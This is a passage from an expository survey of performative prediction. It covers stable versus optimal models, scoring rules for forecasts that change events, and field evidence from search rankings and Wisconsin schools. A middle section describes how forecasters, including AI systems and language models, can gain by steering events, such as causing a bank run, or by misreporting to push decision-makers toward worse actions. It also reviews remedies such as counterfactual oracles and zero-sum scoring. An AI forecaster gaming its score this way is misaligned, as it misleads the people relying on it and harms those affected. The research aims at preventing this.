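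The bank now makes no more mistakes than if nobody could change their score. But its good applicants with scores between 50 and 60 have to pay for extra points that benefit no one. For an applicant who started at 50, the expense equals the full value of the loan. The bank's loss counts only its mistakes, so it leaves out this expense.

### Putting welfare into the loss

One could reply that the loss is at fault in these examples, not optimality. Kim and Perdomo (2022), in *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity*, point out that a loss function can express different aims. Squared error rewards accurate forecasts. If y = 1 is a good outcome, the loss 1 − y leaves out the forecast and rewards only good outcomes. Miller and colleagues had also suggested that the loss should balance accuracy against the side effects of prediction.

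In the radiotherapy example, we could add a penalty w for each death to the squared error:

(forecast − y)² + w(1 − y), where y = 1 if the patient survives.

For patients with fast-growing tumors, a forecast of 30% then has an expected loss of 0.21 + 0.7w, and a forecast just above 60% has an expected loss of about 0.26 + 0.5w. If w is more than 0.25, the second forecast has the lower loss, and the model that minimises performative risk gets these patients treated.

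However, the penalty doesn't change which models are stable. On any fixed set of data, the number of deaths is the same whichever model we evaluate, so the penalty adds the same amount to every model's loss. The harmful model therefore remains stable however large w is. More generally, any term that depends only on the data can influence which model is optimal without changing which models are stable. This is a serious limitation of stability as a goal, because a deployer who cares about outcomes can't express that through the loss.

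The new optimal model isn't satisfactory either. It forecasts just over 60% for patients whose chance is 50%, so that they get treated. That number would mislead doctors and patients who used it for anything else. The problem arises because the same number has to both inform people and determine their treatment.

### Predicting the outcome of each decision

Kim and Perdomo separate these two jobs. Their predictor estimates p(x, d), the chance of the outcome for a person with features x if the decision is d. For the hospital, it predicts survival with and without radiotherapy, as in the first two columns of the table. The hospital can then choose a loss and pick the decision with the lowest expected loss for each patient. If it counts a death as a loss of 1 and the side effects of treatment as a loss of c, it should treat fast-growing tumors if c is below 0.2 and never treat slow-growing ones.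 Another hospital could use the same predictor with a different c.

This approach requires outcome performativity, which means that a person's outcome may depend on their features and on the decision made about them, but the decision doesn't change the features. *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* also assumes yes-or-no outcomes and a finite list of decisions. Within these limits, decisions can affect outcomes in any way.

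Learning the true p(x, d) may be impossible, but the predictor doesn't have to be right about everything. Kim and Perdomo fix a collection of losses and a class of rival decision rules, and require the predictor to match reality in two ways, each to within a small error τ.

- For every rival rule and every loss, the expected loss that the predictor implies must match the real one.
- The same must hold for the rules that the predictor itself recommends.

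The recommended rule is then nearly optimal. Its real loss is at most τ above its predicted loss, and its predicted loss is no higher than any other rule's in the class, because it is chosen to minimize predicted loss. The other rule's predicted loss is at most τ above its own real loss. So for any loss in the collection, the recommended rule's real loss is at most 2τ above that of any other rule in the class. Kim and Perdomo call a predictor with this guarantee a performative omnipredictor.

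They find one by repeatedly looking for a rule and a loss for which predictions and outcomes disagree, and correcting the predictor there. Suppose a treatment raises the chance of survival from 30% to 70% in group A and lowers it from 70% to 30% in group B. If the hospital treats patients at random, neither the group nor the treatment alone is related to survival. A logistic regression with a separate term for each would predict 50% for everyone and give no guidance. But under the rule "treat only group A", 70% of patients would survive rather than the predicted 50%, so the method would find and correct the error.

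The method mainly requires data in which the decision was random, as in a clinical trial. Past records are not enough, since doctors may have treated the patients who were most likely to survive anyway. A hospital can run a trial if it is unsure whether a treatment helps, but it would be wrong to withhold one it knows is effective. Schools and banks face similar limits.

In some settings, even a trial is not enough. Kim and Perdomo exclude strategic classification because applicants who rearrange their accounts to get a better score change their features. *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* also assumes that each decision affects only one person's outcome. This rules out the country road, where a driver's delay depends on what the service tells other drivers. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) describes another line of work, in which a prediction affects the outcome only if the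 prediction is wrong. In those models, someone must say in advance which outcome is desirable.

Kim and Perdomo's method doesn't remove that need. It lets a deployer switch to a different loss later, but only within the original collection, and a loss can weigh only what the data contain. If the hospital records only whether patients survive six months, no choice of loss will reveal which patients were in pain. Deciding what to record is even harder for the video platform, because a viewer whose tastes have narrowed may be perfectly satisfied.

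The deployer also has to want the better loss. A hospital presumably does, but a platform that earns money from watch time may not. Hardt and colleagues say that performative power is only a potential for harm and that showing actual harm requires a separate argument. A firm could use the same power to help its users, but a model that minimises the firm's own loss will help them only where their interests coincide with the firm's.

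## Does rewarding accurate forecasts encourage a forecaster to steer events?

If a forecast can change the event, a forecaster paid only for accuracy can earn more by making the event easier to predict. This gives the forecaster, whether a person or an AI system, a reason to steer events, though a less obvious one than a platform has to steer its viewers when it earns money from watch time.

As in Grunberg and Modigliani's argument, let p be the published forecast, which here is the probability of an event, and let R(p) be the event's actual probability once people have read the forecast. An honest public forecast satisfies p = R(p).

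### When honesty pays

A scoring rule determines a forecaster's reward from the forecast and the outcome. Suppose a forecaster who reports probability p scores p if the event happens and 1 − p if it doesn't. A forecaster who believes the chance is 60% then has an expected score of 0.4 + 0.2p, which is highest at a report of 100%. A proper scoring rule avoids this problem, because no report has a better expected score than the forecaster's actual belief. The rule is strictly proper if every other report has a worse expected score.

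Squared loss, which forecasters call the Brier score, is strictly proper. If the event has a fixed chance q, the forecaster's reported probability p affects only the squared miscalibration, (q − p)², which is zero only when p = q, and not the outcome noise. The logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, is also strictly proper.

If the forecast affects the event, q becomes R(p) and the report also changes the noise, so an inaccurate forecast can have the lowest loss, as in the coin example. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues connect this to the two standards of performative prediction in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023). Under a strictly proper score, a forecast p is performatively stable exactly when it is honest, meaning p = R(p). The forecast with the best expected score is the performative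 optimum, which may not be honest.

### A forecast that can cause a bank run

Suppose depositors read a forecast p of the chance of a run on their bank, and R(p) is the chance of a run after they read it. Any forecast up to 30% reassures them, so the chance of a run is 5%. Any forecast of 70% or more alarms them, so the chance is 95%. Between 30% and 70%, R(p) rises in a straight line. Forecasts of 5%, 50% and 95% are therefore accurate, because each equals the chance of a run that it produces.

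| Forecast | Actual chance of a run | Expected squared loss |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.0475 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.25 |
| 95% | 95% | 0.0475 |

All three are honest, but the 50% forecast has more than five times the loss of either of the others. No forecast does better than 5% or 95%. A forecaster who cares only about the score will therefore push the bank towards near-certain survival or near-certain collapse, and has no reason to prefer survival. If alarming forecasts instead led to a run 97% of the time, an honest forecast of 97% would have a loss of only 0.0291, and the forecaster would score best by causing the run.

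The forecaster could instead keep updating the forecast to match the latest chance of a run. A forecast that starts at 40% moves to 27.5% and then 5%, while one that starts at 60% moves to 72.5% and then 95%. The forecaster never compares the scores of the two end points, so they aren't trying to steer the outcome, but the chance of a run still depends on the starting forecast.

Oesterheld and colleagues give their own bank-run example, in which the probability of a run responds more smoothly to the forecast, and forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% are self-fulfilling. The 10% and 90% forecasts both have an expected squared loss of 0.09. But a forecast of 100% makes a run 94.6% likely and has the lowest expected loss, 0.054. In this case the best-scoring forecast makes a run very likely and also overstates its probability.

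### How inaccurate is the best-scoring forecast?

The expected squared loss of a public forecast is p² + R(p) − 2pR(p). If the best forecast lies strictly between 0 and 1 and R is smooth there, the slope of this loss must be zero, which gives

p − R(p) = R′(p)(p − ½).

The error is therefore the slope of the public's response times the forecast's distance from 50%. It is zero only if the forecast is 50% or small changes to the forecast have no effect. The 5% and 95% forecasts in the first bank-run example are honest because R is flat around them.

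Oesterheld and colleagues prove that if R is drawn at random from a suitably smooth family, the best-scoring forecast is almost never both honest and strictly between 0 and 1. This holds for any twice-differentiable strictly proper score.

They also bound the error. For two outcomes and squared loss, let L be the steepest slope of R. The best-scoring forecast is then at most L/2 from the actual chance and, if L is below 1, at most L/(2(1 − L)) from the only honest forecast. With L = 0.2, these limits are 10 and 12.5 percentage points. In their simulations with straight-line responses, the worst cases reached the limits for slopes up to 0.5.

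They also tried 948 random linear responses with five possible outcomes. The average Euclidean distance between the best-scoring forecast and the actual probabilities was 0.1, equivalent to moving about 7 percentage points from one outcome to another. These random responses may not resemble real ones, but the result suggests that large errors can occur without a specially chosen example.

### Can a better scoring rule fix this?

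Every smooth proper score for two outcomes can be written as

S(p, q) = G(p) + G′(p)(q − p),

where G is a convex function and G(p) is the expected score of an honest forecast p. Putting R(p) in place of q and setting the slope to zero gives an error of

p − R(p) = R′(p) · G′(p)/G″(p).

To keep the error small, we need G″ to be large compared with G′. With the exponential function G(p) = e^(Kp), the error is R′(p)/K, which we can make as small as we like by increasing K.

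However, this score penalizes misreports very unevenly. To keep the error below one percentage point when L = 0.5, K must be 50. The penalty for a small misreport is then over 4,000 times as large near 67% as near 50%. A model trained with this score might learn very little about events whose probability is near 50%. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that any score with such a guarantee has this problem, and that the imbalance grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks.

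With three or more outcomes, no proper score can make the error arbitrarily small for every response of a given steepness.

Even with two outcomes, a nearly honest forecaster can choose between honest forecasts. The exponential score is highest for the largest self-fulfilling probability, so in the bank-run example it would reward causing the run. Asking for the probability that the bank survives would instead reward preventing the run, so whoever writes the question could unintentionally determine whether the run happens.

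Changing the training method avoids giving the forecaster a reason to prefer one honest forecast over another. Oesterheld and colleagues show that the usual methods for reaching stability, such as retraining and no-regret learning, can also lead to honest or nearly honest forecasts under suitable conditions. So can prediction markets in which each trader has little influence. The honest forecast they reach depends on the starting point, among other things, as in the updates from 40% and 60%.

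### When training reveals the incentive

A model may not learn to steer events even when steering is rewarded. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) calls an incentive hidden if the learning algorithm doesn't respond to it, and introduces simple tests to find out which algorithms respond.

In one test, a model predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so the best prediction for each is zero. But if the model predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other will be exactly zero in the next round. The model can therefore make its next task easier by making a larger error now. Models trained with ordinary stochastic gradient descent almost never did this.

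The result changed when population-based training was added. This method trains many models side by side. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth and randomly adjusts settings such as the learning rate. A model that has made its own task easier is more likely to be among the best, so its parameters tend to be copied. Steering was more common with large populations and short intervals, even though the loss function had not changed.

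Another test had an agent play a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Cooperating lowered the immediate reward by 0.5 and raised the next one by 1. The agent was supposed to consider only its immediate reward, so it should have defected. A basic reinforcement learning method did, but population-based training often produced cooperation. Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action, kept cooperating 80–90% of the time in three of five runs, even without population-based training. An agent that usually cooperates has usually also cooperated on the previous move, so it can wrongly attribute the resulting high reward to its current move.

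Krueger and colleagues tried a remedy called context swapping, which rotates the models through copies of the environment so that a different model benefits from each change. This reduced steering to almost the normal level in both tests, though with ten models and the shortest interval, agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time. Context swapping did not work well in a simulated news recommender, where population-based training had improved accuracy but also changed users' interests faster and further. The simulation assumed that recommendations change users, so it shows how a training method can exploit such an effect but not how large the effect is in real life.

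### Language models as forecasters

Developers now use proper scores to train language models to forecast. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu et al., 2026) describes reinforcement learning with the Brier score as a reward. One model with 14 billion parameters matched the accuracy of larger frontier models and was better calibrated.

*How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) compares five proper scores as rewards for the same model. Training with the Brier score gave the best Brier score, and training with the logarithmic score gave the best calibration. Under its usual definition, a third score, Beta(2,8), puts most weight on accuracy at low probabilities. In the bank-run example, an honest forecast of 95% would then have about a quarter of the expected loss of an honest forecast of 5%, so this score would reward the forecaster for causing the run.

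The training questions in that comparison were about news events whose outcomes were already settled, so the model's answers couldn't change them and training never rewarded steering. It is unclear what such a model will do when its forecasts have effects. Hudson (2024) warns in *Joint Scoring Rules* that a model trained only on historical data might still generalise to choosing forecasts for their effects, especially if it searches for the answer with the best expected score. In the discussion of the LessWrong post *Safe predictive agents with joint scoring rules*, one contributor likewise doubted that training on forecasts without effects could produce the right incentives for forecasts that have them.

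Selection after deployment is a more direct risk. A developer might release several versions of a forecaster and keep the one with the best live accuracy. This resembles population-based training, and it favors versions that happen to make events more predictable.

People respond to AI forecasts, even arbitrary ones. In an experiment reported in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026), participants repeatedly chose between taking one box and taking two, while an AI made the same prediction in all five rounds. Its accuracy rose significantly when it always predicted two boxes, but hardly changed when it always predicted one. This is evidence that people can make a forecast come true, but it doesn't show that the AI had learned to exploit them.

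### Forecasts nobody reads

Safety researchers have long considered AI systems that only answer questions, which they call oracles. *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017) proposes a counterfactual oracle. A separate mechanism occasionally erases this oracle's answer before anyone reads it, and the oracle's reward depends only on those occasions. Its best strategy is to predict what would happen if nobody read the answer. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) explains that this removes the incentive to steer events because what happens after people read an answer no longer affects the reward.

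The main objection to the counterfactual oracle is that its forecast describes a situation its readers aren't in. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, argues that the forecast assumes nobody reads it, which is false once somebody does. Suppose the chance of a bank run is 40% if nobody publishes a forecast. The oracle forecasts 40%, but once depositors read this, the chance is 27.5%.

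The objection is weaker when the forecast is a warning. A regulator trying to prevent a run may want to know how likely it is without any intervention. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) makes a similar point, that a useful prediction of a future risk is one that people then prevent from coming true. But a counterfactual oracle can't predict whether publishing the warning would help.

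### Forecasts for each possible action

Like the hospital that compares predicted survival with and without radiotherapy, the regulator could ask for the chance of a run if the central bank lends to the bank and the chance if it doesn't. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) shows that this helps when the forecast affects the outcome only through the action, and nothing else influences both the action and the outcome. The chance of the outcome given the action then doesn't depend on the forecast.

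Forecasting the outcome under each possible decision can provide a correct answer where none existed. For the health ministry that vaccinates only if the forecast is high enough, no single probability of an outbreak is correct, but "100% without vaccination and 0% with it" is correct whatever the ministry does.

However, the forecaster may still have a reason to lie. In an example by Othman and Sandholm (2010), action A has a 50% chance of success and action B has a 25% chance, and the decision-maker picks the action with the higher forecast. If the forecaster is honest, the decision-maker picks A, and the forecaster's expected squared loss is 0.25. If the forecaster says 20% for A and 25% for B, the decision-maker picks B, which halves the chance of success but lowers the forecaster's expected loss to 0.1875. The forecast for B is accurate. Because A is never tried, nobody finds out that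 the forecast for A was false.

Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary proper scores can't prevent such problems in general. One remedy they propose is to penalise only the estimated inaccuracy and leave out the noise. If the forecast for an action is f, and a share p̂ of n cases under that action have the outcome, the penalty is

(p̂ − f)² − p̂(1 − p̂)/(n − 1).

On average, the subtracted term cancels the part of the squared difference due to finite sampling, leaving an expected penalty equal to the squared inaccuracy. Honest forecasts for A and B both have an expected penalty of zero, so the forecaster gains nothing by pushing the decision-maker towards B.

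But the forecaster also loses nothing by it, because the false forecast for A still goes untested. The estimate also needs at least two cases with the same forecast and action, which may be impossible for a single bank. Another remedy is to pay the forecaster mainly according to how good the outcome is for the decision-maker. This aligns their interests, but the decision-maker must be able to put a value on every outcome.

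### Competing forecasters

Hudson's remedy is to have two or more forecasters compete. Each receives its own score minus the average score of the others, so the rewards always sum to zero. Steering the decision-maker towards a more predictable action gives a forecaster no advantage, because it makes the others' task easier too.

Competition can also expose the lie about A. Suppose both forecasters say 20% for A and 25% for B, and the decision-maker uses the most favorable forecast for each action. If one of them switches to an honest 50% for A, the decision-maker picks A. The honest forecaster has an expected loss of 0.25 and the other a loss of 0.34, so the honest forecaster gains 0.09. Hudson proves that in every equilibrium under this rule, the decision-maker picks the best action and all forecasts for it are honest. Among scoring rules that treat all actions, outcomes and forecasters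 alike, only zero-sum rules can achieve this.

The main objection is that the proof assumes all forecasters know the true probabilities. Real forecasters have different information, so one may gain by steering the decision towards questions its rivals know less about. The list of actions must also be detailed enough. If it names restaurants but not dishes, a forecast can still influence what the diner orders.

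Hudson tested the method in a simulation with eight actions and eight outcomes. Without competition, models became better at predicting the chosen action but worse at predicting the others, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving. Zero-sum training prevented these problems and reduced manipulation that a model had already learned. It worked even when both competing forecasts came from the same model with different parts randomly switched off. The test was demanding because Hudson deliberately let models learn from their effect on the decision, but the environment was far simpler than a real decision.

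### Who chooses between honest forecasts?

A forecast of a bank run often has to be public and unconditional. Publishing it can then affect whether the run happens, so the forecaster may have several honest answers to choose from. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) warns that even a purely predictive AI could in effect choose which self-fulfilling prophecy to give.

Heitzig proposes to remove this choice by having the oracle report a range. One end is the chance of the event without any forecast, and the other is the self-fulfilling forecast that repeated updating would reach from there. If the chance of a run without a forecast is 40% and repeated updating would lead to 5%, the oracle would report "5% to 40%". This holds if R is continuous and never falls as the forecast rises, and if announcing a range never provokes a stronger reaction than announcing some single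 forecast within it.

Under this rule, the oracle has no choice about what to report, but its answer depends heavily on the starting point. If it starts at 60%, it reports "60% to 95%". A variant that includes every self-fulfilling forecast gives "5% to 95%" in both cases, which is hardly informative. The oracle must also predict how people would react to ranges it has never published, and Heitzig leaves open how it could learn this.

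*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) separates prediction from the choice of what to publish. Its predictor estimates what would follow from publishing each forecast, but training never rewards it for the consequences of its published forecasts. Developers also must not choose between versions based on their accuracy after deployment, which rules out the kind of selection that caused steering in the experiments by Krueger and colleagues.

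If several forecasts would come true, a separate program chooses between them using written rules that people can audit. Under a rule to minimize harm, the program would publish 5% for the bank. This still steers depositors, but in a direction people have chosen in advance, so they have to agree on what counts as harm. Bengio and colleagues set out requirements for such a system rather than a finished design, and their safety theorem assumes that training doesn't happen to favor dangerous predictors by much.

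## How can a deployer tell which kind of success a model has?

A bank can use data it already has to check whether its model is stable. It splits the cases that arose under the deployed model into two parts, fits a new model to the first part, and compares the two models on the second. If the new model does better by more than chance would explain, the deployed model isn't stable. If it doesn't, the deployed model is stable to within sampling error, provided the bank's fitting method can find the best available model.

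This check can work with a small sample. In the coin example with ε = 0.25, suppose the bank has deployed the optimal model, which forecasts 90% and 10% when the actual chances of repayment are 80% and 20%. A refitted model would have a loss 0.01 lower on the same applicants. About 260 applicants are enough to make this difference twice its standard error, because scoring both models on the same people cancels out most of the random variation in their losses.

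Optimality has no such check because, as Hardt and Mendler-Dünner point out, a deployer generally can't tell from one model's data how another would do once deployed. Suppose a bank forecasts a 40% chance of default for every borrower, and 40% default. If borrowers ignore the forecast and 40% would default anyway, the forecast is optimal, with a loss of 0.24. But if the default rate is 0.2 + 0.5p after a forecast of p, a forecast of 0% would have a loss of only 0.20. The data are the same in both cases, so collecting more of them won't help.

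Good accuracy after deployment doesn't show which kind of success a model has either. Perdomo proved that calibrated forecasts can have the highest performative risk available, and the retrained radiotherapy model was calibrated while its patients did worse.

### Comparing deployed models

To learn the performative risk of another model, the bank has to deploy it or find another source of variation. The most reliable method is to run both models at the same time and assign each applicant to one at random. This takes more data than a stability check because the two groups contain different people. In the coin example, the stable model's risk is 0.1789 and the optimal model's is 0.17. The bank would need about 7,800 applicants in each group to make that difference twice its standard error.

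The bank can use such an experiment to show that a model isn't optimal, since finding one better model is enough. To show that a model is optimal, the bank would also need to bound how the data would respond to all the models it hasn't tried.

Where a deployer can't randomise, a natural experiment may help. Hardt and colleagues use one from search advertising. Showing an advert in the first slot instead of the second added 0.0048 clicks per impression, about 21% of the second slot's usual rate. *When Predictions Shape Reality* also cites work by Cheng, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner on estimating a model's influence without randomised treatment.

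### An experiment on search results

*An engine not a camera* (Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt, 2024) reports a randomised experiment on Google and Bing, run from the users' side. Volunteers installed a browser extension that rearranged their search results. On Google, it chose at random whether to leave the page alone, swap two of the top three results, hide the adverts and shopping boxes, or combine such changes. It did this in about 40 milliseconds, before the page appeared. Over five months, 85 people produced 45,625 usable clicks, nearly 99% of them on Google.

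On Google, the first result normally got 43% of clicks. It got 24% when the extension moved it down one place and about 16% when the extension moved it down two. Adverts and shopping boxes also drew clicks away from it. On searches where Google normally shows a shopping box, moving the first result down one place and adding both cut its clicks by 66%. This matters for competition law because the European Commission fined Google's parent company €2.42 billion in 2017 for demoting rival shopping services while displaying its own prominently.

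These figures are lower bounds on Google's performative power, which is the most it could change clicks on average. Moving the first result down two places changes its share of clicks by 27 percentage points, so Google's power over that share is at least 0.27.

The researchers recruited participants personally, so the sample may not be typical, although the Commission had found a similar effect in Britain for a move of two places. The researchers also assume that rearranging one search doesn't affect what people do in the next, so the experiment measures users' immediate response rather than their reaction to a permanently worse ranking. That reaction could be large, since users were so sensitive to the loss of quality in the Commission's own experiment on Bing that it had to end after a week.

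Mendler-Dünner and colleagues also found that whichever result came first got the most clicks on average. A search engine that ranked results by their latest clicks would therefore tend to keep the same result first. They conclude that all the rankings they tested were close to performatively stable, at least if the search engine doesn't personalise its changes. The finding is good evidence about the top position, but the stability of the whole ranking also depends on the order of the lower results.

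But some of the rankings were better than others. Google's original first result got more clicks in the top position than the second or third result did when the extension moved either one there. So a deployer could have several nearly stable rankings, some of which show users less relevant results.

This is the closest the field evidence comes to comparing stability with optimality. But the experiment tested only a few changes to Google's ranking, and it didn't define a loss or look for the ranking that would minimise it. Nobody seems to have measured the gap between a stable model and an optimal one in the field. The figures given so far come from theory, invented examples and simulations.

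### Wisconsin's early-warning system

From 2012 to 2023, Wisconsin used a model to predict which pupils would graduate from high school on time. The model gave each pupil in grades 5 to 8 a score and a label of low, moderate or high risk. The state recommended that schools attend to high-risk pupils first. If that attention helped those pupils graduate on time, the high-risk label would be self-defeating.

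*Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) tested this with a regression discontinuity design, which compares people just above and just below a cut-off. Pupils got the high-risk label if their predicted chance of graduating, plus a margin of about 0.03, was below 0.785. Pupils just either side of the resulting cut-off, about 0.755, would be very similar but have different labels. If their graduation rates differ, the label is the likely cause. The study made the same comparison at the boundary between low and moderate risk.

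| Change of label | Estimated effect on graduation | 95% confidence interval | Pupils near the cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low to moderate | +2.2 points | −2.7 to +7.1 | 2,746 |
| Moderate to high | +4.8 points | −2.0 to +11.6 | 1,888 |

Farina and Perdomo cite this study as showing a discontinuous jump in graduation at the cut-off, but both intervals in the original include zero, and Perdomo and colleagues say they can't rule out that the labels had no effect. With an estimate of 4.8 points, they would have needed about twice as many pupils near the cut-off for the interval to exclude zero. A jump is plausible, but this study doesn't establish that one occurred. The theory of what happens after a jump doesn't depend on the Wisconsin result.

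Even a clear effect would apply only to pupils near that cut-off, and it wouldn't show what effect a different model would have had. A clear finding of no effect would also be hard to interpret, because schools may have given pupils help that didn't work or no extra help at all. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) notes that the state didn't prescribe how schools should act on the scores or systematically record the help they gave.

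The model ranked pupils fairly well. About 97% of those with a low-risk label graduated on time, compared with fewer than 70% of those with a high-risk label. But its scores were too low. White pupils with a score of around 35%, for example, graduated about 80% of the time. Most of this 45-point gap probably has a cause other than the schools' help, because it is far larger than any effect in the table. One possible cause is the age of the training data, since the 2020–21 model for eighth-graders was trained on pupils who were in that grade five to nine years earlier.

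Perdomo and colleagues also argue that the state could have targeted help just as well using only information about schools and districts. Adding each pupil's record made predictions slightly more accurate, but they found no evidence that this raised graduation rates beyond what the simpler method could have achieved.

### When people respond slowly

An eighth-grader's graduation is more than four years away, so checking the stability of the Wisconsin model takes at least that long. Even where outcomes arrive quickly, people may take time to adapt to a new model. Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2020), in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, give a rule for data with this kind of memory:

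dₜ = Tr(dₜ₋₁; θₜ).

Here dₜ is the data distribution in round t, and Tr is called the transition map. Once the data settle under a fixed model θ, their distribution d_θ satisfies Tr(d_θ; θ) = d_θ. Stability then becomes a property of a distribution and a model together. A pair (d_S, θ_S) is stable if

- d_S no longer changes while θ_S is in use, and
- θ_S has the lowest loss of all available models on d_S.

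A bank that checks only the second condition can be misled. Suppose that, for a forecast p, the default rate moves a fifth of the way each month towards its long-run value of 0.2 + 0.5p. The bank has long forecast 0%, so the default rate is 20%. The bank now changes its forecast to 20%. After one month the default rate is 22%, and refitting would lower the loss by only 0.0004, so the forecast looks almost stable. But after a year the default rate is about 29%, and refitting would lower the loss by 0.009.

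Too short a trial can also make a bank reject the optimal model. Suppose the bank has long used the stable forecast of 40% and now tries the optimal forecast, 0%. In the first month the default rate is still 36%, so the new forecast has a loss of 0.36, compared with 0.24 for the old one. Its monthly loss doesn't fall below the old forecast's until the eighth month, and its total loss doesn't until the twentieth. After a six-month trial, the bank would therefore keep the worse model.

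As Kehrenberg and colleagues explain, the usual definition of the optimum includes only long-term loss, so it leaves out those early losses. A bank that expects to replace its model within a year might reasonably want a different definition.

Slow responses also make retraining less likely to converge. In an example by Brown and colleagues, the next outcome is 1 + εy + εθ, where y is the last outcome, and the loss is squared error. The best fit is always the last outcome, so each retraining changes the model by 2ε times as much as the one before. Retraining converges only if ε is below ½, whereas without the εy term it would converge for any ε below 1. Their general condition for convergence is ε(1 + β/γ) < 1.

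The bank could wait for the data to settle before each retraining, but in this example that wouldn't extend the range of convergence. At ε = 0.6, the settled outcome still rises by 1.5 for every unit increase in θ, so the models keep moving apart. Waiting still makes each stability check more meaningful, and it can reduce the number of retrainings the bank needs.

Some people may also respond faster than others. Brown and colleagues simulated three groups of loan applicants who learned about new models at different speeds. Until retraining converged, the fastest group gained the most from adjusting its features. An average over all applicants would hide this difference.

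### When the data also change for other reasons

If a refitted model beats the deployed one, the deployed model isn't stable on the current data, but its own influence may not be the reason. The economy may have changed. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, combine both causes in one distribution:

Dₜ(θ) = (1 − αₜ)D(θ) + αₜPₜ.

The distribution Pₜ changes over time but doesn't depend on the model, and αₜ is its share of the data in round t. Each round has its own performative risk, PRₜ, and its own stable and optimal models. Instead of looking for one fixed model, Lee and Zrnic compare the deployed models with these moving targets:

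- Stability regret is the sum over all rounds of PRₜ(θₜ) − PRₜ(θₜ^PS).
- Optimality regret is the sum over all rounds of PRₜ(θₜ) − PRₜ(θₜ^PO).

If the learner's method involves chance, the first term in each is an average over that randomness. Low stability regret means only that the deployed models do about as well as the stable ones, or better, so they may themselves be unstable. In the borrower example, a bank that always forecasts 0% has a stability regret of −0.04 per round, because its unstable forecast has a lower risk than the stable one.

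Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the current stable model by at most (1 − αₜ)ρ. If this factor stays below 1, total stability regret is at most proportional to the initial distance plus the total distance the stable model moves. Data that don't depend on the model can help by lowering the factor. With ρ = 1.5, retraining might diverge if all the data depend on the model, but if at least 40% don't (αₜ ≥ 0.4), the factor is at most 0.9.

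Even then, retraining can lag behind the stable forecast. Suppose half of a bank's borrowers respond to its forecast with ε = 0.8, while the default rate of the other half rises by one percentage point a month for unrelated reasons. The stable forecast then rises by 0.83 points a month. A model retrained monthly ends up about 1.4 points below it and stays there as long as the drift continues.

Lee and Zrnic found the same trade-off in a simulation based on 30,000 credit records. Giving the outside component a larger share increased stability regret when that component changed at random each round, but reduced it when the component stayed fixed.

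Outside drift also makes before-and-after comparisons unreliable. If a bank changes models just as a recession begins, its losses will probably rise whichever model it has chosen. Running the old and new models at the same time on separate groups of borrowers avoids this, since the recession affects both groups. One of Lee and Zrnic's methods for reducing optimality regret, a derivative-free search, likewise deploys two slightly different models in each round, which in practice could go to two halves of the population. Its guarantee requires that performative risk be convex in every round and that the optimal model not move too much.

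### Detecting a model's influence

Ordinary drift detectors can show a bank that its data have changed, but not whether its model caused the change. Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future*, propose a detector that intervenes.

1. Divide the range of a feature into sections, and predict 1 in some and 0 in the others, whatever the deployed model would have predicted.
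2. After a fixed number of cases, swap the predictions.
3. Test whether cases in a section become more or less common depending on the prediction they receive.

If they do, the predictions are probably influencing the data. The method assumes that people respond before the predictions swap, and that similar people still fall in the same section after responding. It also becomes less sensitive as the deployed model handles more of the cases. Above all, the deployer must be willing to make arbitrary predictions, which may be acceptable for a few video recommendations but is hardly acceptable for loans or medical treatment.

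In tests on synthetic data, longer trials made detection more likely. The false alarm rate ranged from 0% to 20%, depending on the setting. Gower-Winter and colleagues call these results promising, but their test used a significance level of 1%, so a rate near 20% is a serious weakness. Their more realistic tests used datasets to which they had added the feedback themselves. Even a reliable detection shows only that the model has some influence on its data, and such a model could be stable, optimal, both or neither.

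### When a trial group reacts differently

Deployers often try a model on a small group before releasing it to everyone. This can fail even if the group is a perfect random sample. Suppose the country road would normally be 10% full, but would fill to 90% if every driver saw a forecast that it would be empty. If the navigation service shows that forecast to only 5% of drivers, the road might fill to 14%. The forecast would look nearly right in the trial, but a full release would jam the road.

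In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) study how much a deployer can learn about a population from a sample when either or both respond to the model. They assume only that the response is limited in sensitivity. In the worst case, people in the sample make the predictions come true while the rest of the population does the opposite, so the model fits the sample very well but fails on release.

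Their bounds depend on m/n, where n is the number of people in the sample and m is the number whose data change after a deployment. The guarantee for everyone else weakens as this share grows. They describe this as a trade-off between changing the world and learning from it. For example, a job center that uses predictions to help more of its clients will have less reliable data for predicting how new clients would fare.

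Retraining on the altered sample also weakens the guarantee, and if responses are strong, it can weaken exponentially with the number of rounds. But each round gives the deployer another chance to observe how many people respond. Rodemann and colleagues therefore suggest releasing the first model, which has the tightest bound, and using the later rounds only to estimate the response. This estimate relies on the sample and the population responding at the same rate, which they would not do in the case of the country road.

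Rodemann and colleagues illustrate the bounds with German employment records. Of 60,147 people who lost their jobs in 2012, 1,816 had a change in at least one recorded feature within 14 days. Because records of actual predictions are rarely available, they treat these changes as if they were responses to a model. Under that assumption, with 95% confidence, the retrained model's loss on the original population would exceed its training loss by at most about 0.3. This guarantee is loose, because forecasting 50% for everyone gives a loss of only 0.69 on the same scale.

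Sampling error accounts for 0.01 of that 0.3. The other 0.29 comes from the 3% of people whose data changed, so a larger sample with the same share of changes would hardly improve the guarantee.
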